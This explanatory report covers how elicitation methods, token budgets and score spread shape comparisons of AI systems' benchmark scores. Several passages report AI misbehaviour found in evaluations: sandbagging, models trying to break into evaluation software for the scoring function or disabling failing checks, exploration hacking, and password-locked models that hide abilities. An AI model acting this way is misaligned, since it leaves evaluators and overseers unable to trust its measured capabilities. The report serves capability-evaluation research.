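# How elicitation strength and narrow score spread affect measured differences between AI systems

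## What does a difference between two AI systems' scores measure?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers, governments and independent evaluators run AI systems on benchmarks and compare their scores to judge whether one system is more able than another, or whether a new model is close to having a dangerous skill. The scores depend partly on elicitation, which is everything an evaluator does to bring out a good performance, from the wording of a question to the software tools provided. Uneven elicitation can make two equally able systems score differently, or hide a real difference in ability. When a study covers many systems and asks a question such as whether larger ones do better, the answer also depends on spread, which is how much the systems and their scores vary. A narrow spread can make a strong relationship look weak.

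A model is a trained program. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "system" to mean one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface. A score is the result of one test under one set of conditions, such as 60 correct answers out of 100. A capability is what a system can do on a kind of task under suitable conditions, such as solving linear equations however the question is worded.

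A system's capability has to be inferred from its score. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that anyone who reads a benchmark result as evidence of capability already relies on a theory of what capability is, usually without stating it. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) offers one such theory. It sorts test items into groups that share a background condition, a type of task, a solving operation and a required form of answer, and it defines capability as a pattern of performance that holds steady across a group. On that view, a benchmark's overall percentage is a noisy mixture, and two models with the same percentage may have quite different capabilities.

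### What ten points can contain

Suppose one model answers 60 of a benchmark's 100 questions correctly and another answers 70. Part of the ten-point difference may reflect capability, meaning that the higher-scoring model can solve problems that the other cannot solve under any reasonable conditions. Most readers of a league table want to know about this part.

Part of the difference between two systems' scores may come from elicitation. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote supporting software for a small model, GPT-5.4-mini. With the best of that software, the small model outscored on all four benchmarks the larger GPT-5.4, which had none. Ranking the two models' capability by those scores would put the small model above the large one.

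Familiarity with the test can also contribute to a difference in scores. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union that works on measuring AI, warns that systems trained on a benchmark's contents or formats may score higher than they would on unseen material. A model that saw the questions in training may recall the answers. Familiarity with the format can help too, because a model trained on many four-option questions may reply with a single letter, while an equally knowledgeable model writes a paragraph that the automatic grader cannot read.

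Chance also affects scores in two ways. First, a model may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. NAAIMES notes that this happens even at temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness from word choice, because of factors such as how a provider's servers batch requests. Second, the questions are a sample, and a different set of similar questions might have suited one of the models better. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes two measures that evaluators tend to conflate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions and carries more uncertainty. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized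 accuracy.

Scores are usually reported as single percentages, without their uncertainty, which can be large. If the 100 questions are a random draw and the two models' errors are unrelated, the margin of error on a difference between 60 and 70 percent is about 13 points either way at the 95 percent level, so the ten-point gap may be due to chance. With 1,000 questions, the margin falls to about 4 points. Models often fail the same questions, and when they do, comparing their results question by question narrows the margin.

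It helps to write the parts as a sum. Call the elicitation gap the difference between the score an evaluator obtained and the score that stronger elicitation would obtain from the same system. Let capability stand for the score under strong elicitation on an unfamiliar test, with luck averaged out. Then, roughly:

score = capability − elicitation gap + familiarity + chance

and, for two systems:

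difference in scores = difference in capability − difference in elicitation gaps + difference in familiarity + difference in chance

If both models in the example would reach 80 under strong elicitation, their elicitation gaps are 20 and 10 points, and the whole ten-point difference comes from elicitation. If the lower-scoring model would reach 85 and the other 75, the lower-scoring model is the more capable one. The sum is only an accounting identity, because its parts interact. For instance, showing the required answer format may greatly help a model that has had little practice with it and hardly help one that has had a lot.

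### The means of elicitation

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes elicitation as unlocking or enhancing a model's latent abilities after training. Methods range from rewording the prompt to changing the model itself.

Prompting is choosing the text given to the model, such as adding "give only the final number" to an arithmetic question. Few-shot examples are solved cases the evaluator puts in the prompt, such as three sentences with their French translations before the sentence to translate. In chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. For 17 × 24, it writes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then adds them to get 408. Evaluators once had to request these steps, but the models now called reasoning systems produce them without being asked.

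A scaffold, which many sources call a harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of actions. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an external calculator that improves a system's mathematics. A fuller scaffold for programming might let the model run its code, read the error message and try again. Scaffolds can raise scores considerably. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.488 without a scaffold and 0.763 across 57 runs with one.

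A token budget is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may read and write while working on a task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) count everything the tested model reads and writes toward this budget, including its reasoning. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many disciplines, they put the typical published budget at 64,000 tokens per attempt and allowed 5 million themselves.

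None of these measures alters the model. In an update on capabilities, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) classes such techniques as inference-time enhancements. Inference is the stage at which a finished model produces output. Training does alter the model, by adjusting its weights, the numbers it learned from data. Post-training follows the first and largest round of training. For example, a developer may reward a model for mathematical answers that a program can verify. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of material, such as a thousand solved exam questions before the exam. Developers fine-tune as part of post-training, but an evaluator can also do it as a strong form of elicitation. It then becomes harder to tell whether the training brought out an existing ability or taught a new one.

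Elicitation strength has no agreed scale. If one evaluator uses an elaborate prompt and few tokens, and another uses a bare prompt and millions of tokens, there is no standard way to tell which elicited more strongly. It is more practical to state the method and the effort, such as five solved examples, a Python tool, 5 million tokens and ten attempts. The terminology isn't standardized either. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) uses "Scaffolding" for a simple chain-of-thought prompt with no software around it. When NIST (2026) invited comments on a draft guide to benchmark evaluation, it asked which terms the field should standardize.

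### Why a score is usually a lower bound

A success shows that a system can do the task, but a failure may mean either that the system lacks the ability or that the evaluator did not elicit it. McFadyen and colleagues compare the common practice of giving a system one attempt and a modest token budget to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. They used budgets ten to a thousand times the usual size, but still describe their results as a lower bound on what simple methods can elicit, because they did not build special software for each benchmark.

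A score can also understate a model's capability for other reasons. The model's safeguards may lead it to refuse a question it could answer. A provider may serve the model in a degraded form, with a shorter context window or with its weights stored at lower precision. The model may also sandbag, which means performing below its capabilities on a test, potentially to avoid restrictions. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that protective measures must therefore cover more capability than a test has demonstrated, and that nobody can say with certainty how much more.

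A score can also be too high. Familiarity with the questions inflates it, and so does a lucky draw of questions. Models sometimes find the answers online or disable a failing check instead of solving the task. An evaluator can also inflate the score by trying many prompts on the same questions and reporting the best result, which partly reflects a fit to those particular questions. To prevent this, NAAIMES recommends strictly separating the items into a handful for exploration, a larger set for tuning the prompts and settings, and an untouched set for the published result.

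More elaborate elicitation does not always produce a higher score. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* compared prompts on 1,317 problems. Simple chain of thought scored 96.36 percent, and a more elaborate prompt scored 2.36 points lower.

Lower bounds on two systems' capabilities do not give a lower bound on the difference between them. If one system can reach at least 70 and another at least 60, the first may be ahead by ten points, or by thirty, or it may be behind. Giving both systems the same set-up does not remove the problem, because a prompt that suits one may suit the other badly. The NAAIMES guide accordingly advises evaluators always to grade answers by the same criteria, but to decide whether to hold prompts and settings constant based on their aim. Identical prompts suit a test of the prompt itself, but an evaluator who wants to know what each model can do may need a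 different prompt for each.

### Spread and correlation

Many studies examine a whole group of systems rather than two, to test whether two measurements are correlated, for instance whether models that do well in mathematics also do well in programming. Here are five invented models, with scores in percent. Models C and D have the same mathematics scores, 60 and 70, as the pair above.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
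|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 |
| B | 50 | 45 |
| C | 60 | 40 |
| D | 70 | 60 |
| E | 80 | 75 |

The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, a typical distance from the average. The mathematics scores average 60, and the five models lie 20, 10, 0, 10 and 20 points away from it. Square those distances, average the squares and take the square root, and the standard deviation comes to about 14 points. For programming it is about 16. (Studies that treat their models as a sample from a larger population divide by one fewer than the number of models, which gives slightly larger figures.)

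Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. To calculate it, we express each model's score on each test as the number of standard deviations above or below that test's average (negative if below), multiply each model's two numbers, and average the products. The correlation ranges from −1, when all the points lie on a falling line, to 1, when they all lie on a rising line, and 0 means there is no straight-line relationship. For the five models, it is 0.94.

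A rank correlation uses only the order of the scores. The two tests order the models identically except that B and C change places. Spearman's rho, which is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, is 0.9. Kendall's tau compares pairs of models. The tests order nine of the ten possible pairs the same way and one the opposite way, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. If model E had scored 95 in programming instead of 75, both rank correlations would stay the same, but the Pearson correlation would fall to 0.90 because the points would lie less close to a straight line.

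A change in elicitation can affect the gap between two systems differently from the correlation across many. B and D are 15 points apart in programming. If better elicitation raises every model's programming score by a fifth, that gap grows to 18 points, but the correlation stays the same because multiplying all the scores by the same number does not affect it. If instead only B gains ten points, because the old prompt suited it badly, the gap shrinks to 5 points and the Pearson correlation falls to 0.86, but the order of the five models does not change.

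If we drop A and E from the study and keep every other score the same, the gap between B and D is still 15 points. But the standard deviation of the mathematics scores falls from about 14 to about 8, the Pearson correlation from 0.94 to 0.72, and Spearman's rho from 0.9 to 0.5, although no model's abilities have changed. Three models are far too few for a real study, but a narrower spread, which statisticians call range restriction, usually lowers correlations in larger samples too.

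A reader of published scores therefore needs to know whether stronger elicitation widens, narrows or preserves the gaps between systems. The reader also needs to know how much a measured correlation can weaken when the systems in a sample are more alike, even if the underlying relationship is real.

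## How far can stronger elicitation raise one system's score?

Stronger elicitation can turn a failing score into a good one or change nothing, depending on the task, the method and how much elicitation the system has already had. The methods are hard to rank because researchers have tested them on different benchmarks, and a ten-point gain on a mathematics test may not be equivalent to a ten-point gain on a programming test.

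### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit. Models trained with more computation generally score higher, so the benefit of a method can be expressed as the extra training computation that would have brought the same improvement. They call this the compute-equivalent gain and calculate it in four steps:

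1. Measure the score *p* of a model trained with an amount of computation *C*, without the method.
2. Measure the score *p\** of a model trained with the same computation, with the method.
3. Estimate *C′*, the training computation that a model without the method would need to reach *p\**.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is *C′/C*.

Toolformer, for example, is a fairly small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Its training took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations, but it outscored GPT-3, whose training took about 3.1 × 10²³, on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. A model without tools would need more computation than GPT-3 to match it on those questions, so the gain was more than 20. Toolformer also had a translation tool, but its translation scores did not improve significantly, so the gain there was 1.

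Davidson and colleagues based their estimates on results from other papers and ran no experiments of their own. Often they could find only a larger model that still scored lower, so the estimate is a minimum for the gain. Here are some of their estimates.

| Method | Test | Compute-equivalent gain | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | SuperGLUE (language understanding) | more than 26 | 5 to 50 times as much |
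| Chain of thought | GSM8K (school mathematics) | about 9 | up to 10 times |
| Tools (Toolformer) | Facts, mathematics, dates | more than 20 | unchanged |
| Tree-search scaffold | HumanEval (programming) | more than 10 | about 80 times |
| Trained verifier choosing among 100 answers | GSM8K | more than 26 | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on technical papers | MATH (competition mathematics) | more than 67 | unchanged |
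| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on human feedback | Following instructions | more than 3,900 | unchanged |

AISI describes the benefit of elicitation as comparable to multiplying training computation by five to twenty. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, gives the same range in its summary of the paper. The range fairly describes a typical result but is not an upper limit. Most of the methods in the paper had gains above 5, many had gains above 20, and many of the figures are minimums.

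The unit also has weaknesses. The gain depends heavily on the test. Solved examples gave a gain of more than 26 on SuperGLUE but only about 2 on two other benchmarks. A method's inventors may also have picked benchmarks that suit it. A very large gain may even mean that training computation does little for the task. If ten times the computation adds one point, a method that adds three points has a gain of 1,000. Davidson and colleagues assumed a steady relationship of this kind for the model Minerva and got a gain of 1,200,000 on one benchmark, and they regard some of these estimates as implausibly high. A follow-up, *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, concluded that there was too little data for forecasting and that researchers needed to run experiments, especially on how well the methods combine.

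### From prompt wording to choosing among answers

A model that has had only its first round of training continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with more questions. Better wording makes a useful answer more likely. A suitable prompt raised human judges' ratings of GPT-3 more than a 130-fold increase in the model's size did. Developers now train their models to follow instructions before release, so better wording improves the answers less. Davidson and colleagues likewise found smaller gains from chain of thought in more recent models.

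Solved examples show the model what the task is and what form the answer should take, and chain of thought lets it build each step on the one before.

Tools let a model hand tasks it performs unreliably, such as long multiplication, to a program that performs them correctly. They can also supply information the model lacks. A scaffold lets the model act on results. In the tree-search scaffold in the table, the model writes code, tests it, comments on what went wrong and uses the test results to decide which version to develop further. With this scaffold, GPT-3.5 outscored a plainly prompted GPT-4 on HumanEval. A model without tools cannot begin some tasks, such as carrying out a chemistry experiment with laboratory equipment, so a compute-equivalent gain has no meaning for them.

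Tools also give models more opportunities to cheat. AISI notes that models have tried to break into the evaluation software to find the scoring function, so evaluators need to read the records of successful runs as well as counting the successes.

Repeated sampling takes advantage of chance variation in a model's answers. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, and its attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^*k*. That is 65 percent for ten attempts and nearly 100 percent for a hundred. The evaluator still has to pick out the correct answer. A majority vote selects the most common answer, so it can succeed when the right answer appears in only 30 attempts out of 100, but it fails if the same wrong answer appears in 40. The evaluator can instead use a verifier, a model trained to judge whether an answer is correct. In the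 experiment behind the table's figure, a model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) wrote 100 solutions to each problem and a verifier chose one, which together outscored a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters.

### Larger token budgets

A larger token budget lets a model with tools test its work, recover from a mistake or try another approach. To measure the effect, evaluators can give every run a large budget and record how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. If three runs out of ten succeed within 1 million tokens and two more succeed within 10 million, the success rate is 30 percent at the smaller budget and 50 percent at the larger one. Plotting the success rate against the budget gives a curve, and an ordinary benchmark score is one point on it.

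These curves used to flatten early. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, explains that earlier models lost track of their progress and recovered poorly from failures, so extra tokens mostly added cost. AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens per attempt and compared older models with some released in November 2025. The newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after the budget grew from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

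Success rates in these tests rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of points. If a doubling adds 4 points, going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, a little over four doublings, adds about 17 points. Adding another 17 would take a budget of 1 billion tokens. At 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. A single run is affordable, but an evaluation needs many tasks and several runs of each. AISI also cautions that it tested only cybersecurity tasks, had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, and could not fully separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

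AISI's later post, *More compute, more capability*, expresses the effect as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, at which a model has a given chance of success. For the most capable models on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the horizon at an 80 percent chance of success was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. AISI attributes this to the tokens needed for a task rising roughly in proportion to the time a person would take, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

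Results in other subjects are more mixed. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models much larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Scores rose by about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam when the budget grew from 64,000 to 5 million tokens. They also rose by about 12 points on FrontierMath's research-level mathematics problems when the budget grew from 1 million to 10 million, but that figure comes from only twelve problems. On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, the gain was 0.3 points.

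The size of a gain also depends on where the measurement starts. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising budgets above the largest in common use added 1.3 points on TerminalBench and 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, two software benchmarks. AISI reports an improvement of about 25 percent on the same benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Most of the benefit comes within the range evaluators already use, so an evaluator at the lower end would miss it.

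A model may also leave much of its budget unused. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers in one run and stopped the run if three in a row were essentially the same. When the models weren't told whether their answers were right, 98 percent of runs on Humanity's Last Exam stopped because of repetition, and only 2 percent used up the budget. On TerminalBench, where models work at a computer's command line, about a third of the runs used it up. Raising the limit would do little for a model that has stopped producing new answers.

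Using the same tokens differently can still help such a model. On Humanity's Last Exam, the model gained 9 points from repeated submissions, and 25 when it was told whether each answer was correct. Splitting the token budget among ten separate attempts, instead of one long one, raised the average success rate on that exam from 42 to 61 percent. The same split raised the rate from 50 to 78 percent on HealthBench, where a longer single run had brought almost no gain. A flat curve can therefore result from how a model was allowed to work as well as from the limit of its ability.

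For these figures, McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right, and the ten attempts as successful if any one of them was. On most of the benchmarks, scoring only the first or last answer in a run gave lower results. A user who cannot recognize the right answer would therefore do worse than these figures suggest. A programmer who can run tests on the code gets feedback similar to that in the experiment, but a patient asking for medical advice does not.

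Even very large token budgets may not be enough to show the strongest models' best performance. AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on simulated network attacks with 100 million tokens, and its performance was still improving at the end. McFadyen and colleagues included a newer version of the model in their study. On one of these attacks, its performance leveled off before 100 million tokens, after it had completed most of the steps.

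### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, can be very effective when the examples are good. Google researchers fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on carefully prepared scientific papers, and it then outscored a model with 540 billion parameters on competition mathematics. The fine-tuning took about 10 percent as much computation as the original training, so it probably added some mathematical ability as well as bringing out ability the model already had.

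In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. This requires a way to recognize good answers, but no one has to write examples of them. The largest figure in the table above comes from a combination of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that made GPT-3 better at following instructions. Davidson and colleagues call that figure overly optimistic because the training optimized for human preference, which is also what the test measured. The gain was small or absent on many other language benchmarks.

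Reinforcement learning can also change how a model uses its tokens. OpenAI used it to train o1, an early reasoning model, to work through problems at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* measures the compute-equivalent gain from this step, which is how much more initial training GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. Epoch AI treats the reinforcement learning as an algorithmic advance, but an evaluator who applied similar training to a finished model might call it elicitation.

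In March 2024, METR, an organization that evaluates AI agents, published an experiment that compared a developer's post-training with an evaluator's efforts on the same model. The experiment used 195 moderately easy tasks, such as building a simple web server, repairing a faulty one, answering science questions with a browser and making rough numerical estimates. Each agent had up to 500,000 tokens per task.

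METR first kept the scaffold simple and changed only the version of GPT-4. The base model, without OpenAI's post-training, succeeded on 5 percent of the tasks, with a margin of error of 2 points. The version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30 percent, with a margin of 6 points. Using unrounded scores, METR puts the improvement at 26 points, about as much as its most elaborate agent gained when METR replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.

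METR then kept the June 2023 model and improved the scaffold, adding tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the most elaborate version, the agent proposed eight possible actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them. The success rate rose 8 points to 38 percent, again with a margin of 6 points, but the gain was not statistically significant. Two scaffolds that METR adapted from public projects did noticeably worse than its own simple one, so a careless choice of scaffold can lower a score.

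METR gives two reasons for caution in applying these numbers elsewhere. First, it chose tasks it expected to be near the agents' level, and for some groups of tasks it checked beforehand that a GPT-4 Turbo agent could solve at least one. A set with more very easy and very hard tasks would probably have shown smaller differences. Second, METR developed its techniques mainly on GPT-4 and then transferred them to GPT-3.5 Turbo. With equal effort, GPT-3.5 Turbo might have done better, which would have made the step between the two models smaller. OpenAI's post-training would then have been worth more than one such step.

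The experiment suggests only that, for the models of 2023, post-training for following instructions made a large difference and a modest further effort by outsiders made a small one. METR expected substantial room for improvement. Its agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, a small fraction of the budgets that AISI's newer models used productively.

### Testing elicitation on hidden abilities

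Researchers can test elicitation methods by training a model to hide an ability they know it has, then checking which methods recover it. If a method fails, it cannot be because the model lacked the ability.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained a model to give good answers when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password. Performance with the password showed how much there was to recover. The tasks included programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining errors in code.

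Putting solved examples in the prompt did not help, and neither did some simple tricks for getting around a model's restrictions, but fine-tuning worked well. For tasks that required a long answer, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions required a few hundred. One example cannot teach a model to program, so fine-tuning must have brought out an ability that was already there. Often the examples did not have to cover the whole subject. Fine-tuning on one branch of mathematics recovered performance in the others.

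When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, as examples, the locked model ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below its own performance with the password. Adding more examples did not close the gap. If an evaluator's experts are less able than the model, even the best available examples may therefore hold down the model's score.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need good examples, and it recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining code errors. But it worked only if the locked model's visible answers were already good enough. On mathematics problems, a locked model that imitated a very weak model almost never produced a correct solution, so training had little to reward.

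*The Elicitation Game* (2025) repeated the test with an ability that was harder to recover. Besides password-locked models, it used models trained with circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce a certain kind of output. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability from both kinds of model, but activation steering, which alters the model's internal signals while it runs, did not. In programming, only fine-tuning recovered the ability from the circuit-broken models. Combining methods seemed to help.

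The two studies disagree about prompting on multiple-choice questions, which may be because their models were trained differently. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their multiple-choice model to answer poorly even after seeing correct examples. They note that the result of any such test depends on how thoroughly the ability was hidden and how strong the elicitation method is. Both studies still found fine-tuning to be the most dependable way to recover a hidden ability.

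The comparison with ordinary models is limited because an ability might be hidden for more complicated reasons than a missing password. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained their model specifically to perform well when it saw the password, which may have made the ability easier to bring out. In a separate experiment with small models, abilities locked from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to recover as abilities locked afterwards. The tests cannot show what a model might achieve with new tools or with enough training to learn something new.

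### When an elicited score can bound what others will achieve

A score is normally a lower bound on what a system can do, but a safety decision requires an upper bound on what will happen once people use it. An elicited score can serve as that upper bound if the evaluators are better at elicitation than anyone they are concerned about. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives the example of a red team, a group that acts as attackers, with 100 full-time contractors. Such a team would probably be larger and more skilled than all the terrorists who act alone. If the team cannot get a model to do something dangerous, those terrorists probably cannot either.

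This argument works only if the team has at least the same model access, tools and token budget as the people it represents. AISI therefore uses elicitation experiments to model attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources. A test with a bare prompt and 64,000 tokens might represent a casual user fairly well, but not a government agency that can fine-tune the model and pay for thousands of long runs.

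The bound weakens over time as people discover better methods. Redwood Research suggests that developers repeat their evaluations as scaffolds and training techniques improve. This works while the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can restrict or withdraw it. Once the weights are published or stolen, a new evaluation may reveal a danger that nobody can undo. Redwood Research doubts that any red team could substitute for everything the machine-learning community will eventually do with a model.

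METR and Davidson and colleagues both recommend a safety margin for this reason, but the evidence gives little guidance on its size. METR's added effort raised the score by 8 points, which might have been due to chance, while a larger token budget lengthened recent models' time horizon on cybersecurity tasks sevenfold. A margin based on one kind of task or one generation of models could be much too small or too large for another.

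A model might perform worse in a test than in use because of its own behaviour, and ruling this out requires a different argument. The model might be sandbagging, avoiding harmful tasks or imitating what a person would do. Redwood Research examines whether evaluators can rule this out by prompting a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to carry out any request. That training should remove a general reluctance to do harmful tasks, because the reluctance would also show up during training. It might not remove sandbagging that is confined to a few important tests.

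Redwood Research thought such targeted sandbagging was unlikely in the models available at the time, because they could barely do the necessary reasoning, but it noted that nobody had studied this rigorously. Evaluators can also look for signs of it, such as a sudden break in the trend from smaller to larger models, or a model that fails easy questions but answers hard ones. These signs are less useful for unfamiliar skills, where nobody knows what a normal result looks like.

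Fine-tuning gives a stronger basis for a bound, but the training has to correct the same underperformance that would affect the test. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and uses five for fine-tuning and five for testing. If the model underperforms on only one task, and that task is in the test set, fine-tuning may not correct it. The examples must also be at least as good as the model's best work. People can spend a week writing an example of something a model does in five minutes, which helps while models are only slightly better than people. But a model's best strategy may not resemble a human one. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to copy the experts might make them worse.

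Reinforcement learning lets a model find its own strategies, but it can only strengthen the ones the model tries. A model could in principle avoid its best strategies during training so that they are never rewarded, which researchers call exploration hacking. One remedy is to tell the model which strategy to try and check that it does, but this only works if people can think of the strategy and recognize whether the model is carrying it out properly.

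The most direct way to check these arguments is to hide a model's abilities deliberately and test whether a method recovers them. If a method recovers abilities hidden in several different ways, researchers have more reason to trust it on a model whose abilities nobody knows. However, researchers can hide only abilities they have already seen the model use, so these experiments can show that a method recovers performance up to that level, but not whether the model could do better.

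## Does stronger elicitation widen or narrow the gap between systems?

Stronger elicitation can widen the gap between two systems' scores or narrow it, and it can do either while helping both systems equally. A formula with invented numbers shows how. Suppose a system's chance of success on a task is

success rate = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability + elicitation − difficulty)))

Here exp(*x*) is *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. When ability plus elicitation equals the difficulty, the success rate is 50 percent. It rises toward 100 percent as the sum exceeds the difficulty and falls toward 0 as the sum drops below it. Suppose one system has an ability of 1 and another has an ability of 0, the difficulty is 0, and both receive the same elicitation.

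| Elicitation | Stronger system | Weaker system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 26.9% | 11.9% | 15.0 points |
| 0 | 73.1% | 50.0% | 23.1 points |
| +2 | 95.3% | 88.1% | 7.2 points |

The systems are one unit of ability apart in every row. The gap in their scores is largest in the middle row because the curve is steepest around 50 percent. Near either end, where a system fails or passes almost everything, the same difference in ability produces a smaller gap in scores.

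Whether stronger elicitation widens or narrows the gap depends on the test's difficulty. On this test, raising elicitation from 0 to +2 narrows the gap from 23.1 to 7.2 points. On a harder test (difficulty 3), the same increase widens it from 7.2 to 23.1 points. So if an evaluator adds tools and the gap shrinks, that alone doesn't show that the tools helped the weaker system more.

Converting the scores to log-odds removes this effect. The log-odds of a score is the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate. A score of 95.3 percent becomes 3 and a score of 88.1 percent becomes 2, so the systems are 1 apart, as in the other two rows. If the distance in log-odds changes, one system has gained more than the other. The conversion is only approximate for real benchmarks, which mix easy and hard tasks and contain some faulty ones. It is also very sensitive near the top of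 the scale. On a test of 100 questions, going from 98 to 99 correct answers adds 0.70 to the log-odds, compared with 0.04 for going from 50 to 51.

Unequal elicitation can reverse the order of two systems as well as change the size of the gap. If only the weaker system gets the extra +2, it scores 88.1 percent and the stronger one scores 73.1 percent. METR's 2024 experiment carried a mild form of this risk because METR had tuned its techniques mainly on the stronger model.

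### Why one system may gain more than the other

A ceiling on scores compresses gaps even when both systems gain equally, as in the last row of the table. Two other mechanisms change the gap in log-odds as well as in scores. A scaffold can narrow the gap by supplying something the weaker model lacks. For example, a program that lists which characters in a story have seen an object move removes a common cause of error for a model that loses track of this, but adds little for a model that already tracks it. Stronger elicitation can also widen the gap if the stronger model makes better use of it. A search tool is most useful to a model that can identify relevant results, and a large token budget is most useful to one that can detect its own mistakes.

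The clearest evidence of narrowing comes from *AI4AI at Test-Time*, in which five strong models each wrote scaffolds for two weaker ones, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-flash, with three attempts for each. Its four benchmarks test theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. GPT-5.4-mini's average score rose from 49 percent to 75, and Gemini-3.5-flash's from 76 to 87, so the gap fell from 27 points to 12.

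| Benchmark | GPT-5.4-mini, without and with scaffold | Gemini-3.5-flash, without and with scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 50% → 89% | 49% → 92% |
| Hi-ToM | 57% → 73% | 82% → 77% |
| MMToM-QA | 41% → 70% | 75% → 84% |
| MuMA-ToM | 47% → 71% | 98% → 96% |

The ceiling explains some of this narrowing, because Gemini-3.5-flash had only two points left to gain on MuMA-ToM. But the distance between the two averages also shrank in log-odds, from about 1.2 to 0.8, so the weaker model did gain more. A ceiling cannot explain why Gemini-3.5-flash lost five points on Hi-ToM, where it had plenty of room to improve. The scaffolds apparently interfered there with a model already doing well. On BigToM, where the two models started level, both gained about 40 points and the gap hardly changed.

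Across benchmarks and builders, gains from scaffolding correlated at 0.75 with the room a model had left to improve. Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because both quantities depend on the score without a scaffold. When that score is low by chance, both are larger.

This kind of narrowing can also remove the information an evaluator wants. Of the 57 scaffolds written for GPT-5.4-mini in the main experiment, 31 included a program that worked out some answers by fixed rules. When the program answers a question, any model inside the scaffold gets the same score on it. With UserHarness, a scaffold people designed for such tests, GPT-5.4-mini scored 93.9 percent and Gemini-3.5-flash scored 94.1 percent. Those scores help someone choosing the cheaper model for this job, but they provide almost no evidence about which model reasons better unaided.

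Telling a model to reason step by step can also supply something it lacks, but Davidson and colleagues found that this helps more recent models less. *AI4AI at Test-Time* attributes the gains from its scaffolds mainly to moving the reasoning into code and enforcing the answer format, although 45 of the 57 scaffolds told GPT-5.4-mini to reason step by step. A chain-of-thought prompt will therefore probably narrow the gap between an early model and a recent one, and have little effect on the gap between two recent ones.

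Larger token budgets have tended to widen the gaps between systems. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, newer models kept improving at budgets where older ones had stopped, so the two generations looked more alike at small budgets than at large ones.

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) also found that scaffolds caused some widening of the gap between models. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models with three scaffolds and planned three attempts at each of 139 questions. ReAct, the simplest scaffold, has the model alternate between reasoning and acting. The planner-actor-rater scaffold has separate roles for planning, doing and reviewing the work. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes a plan without using tools and then follows it.

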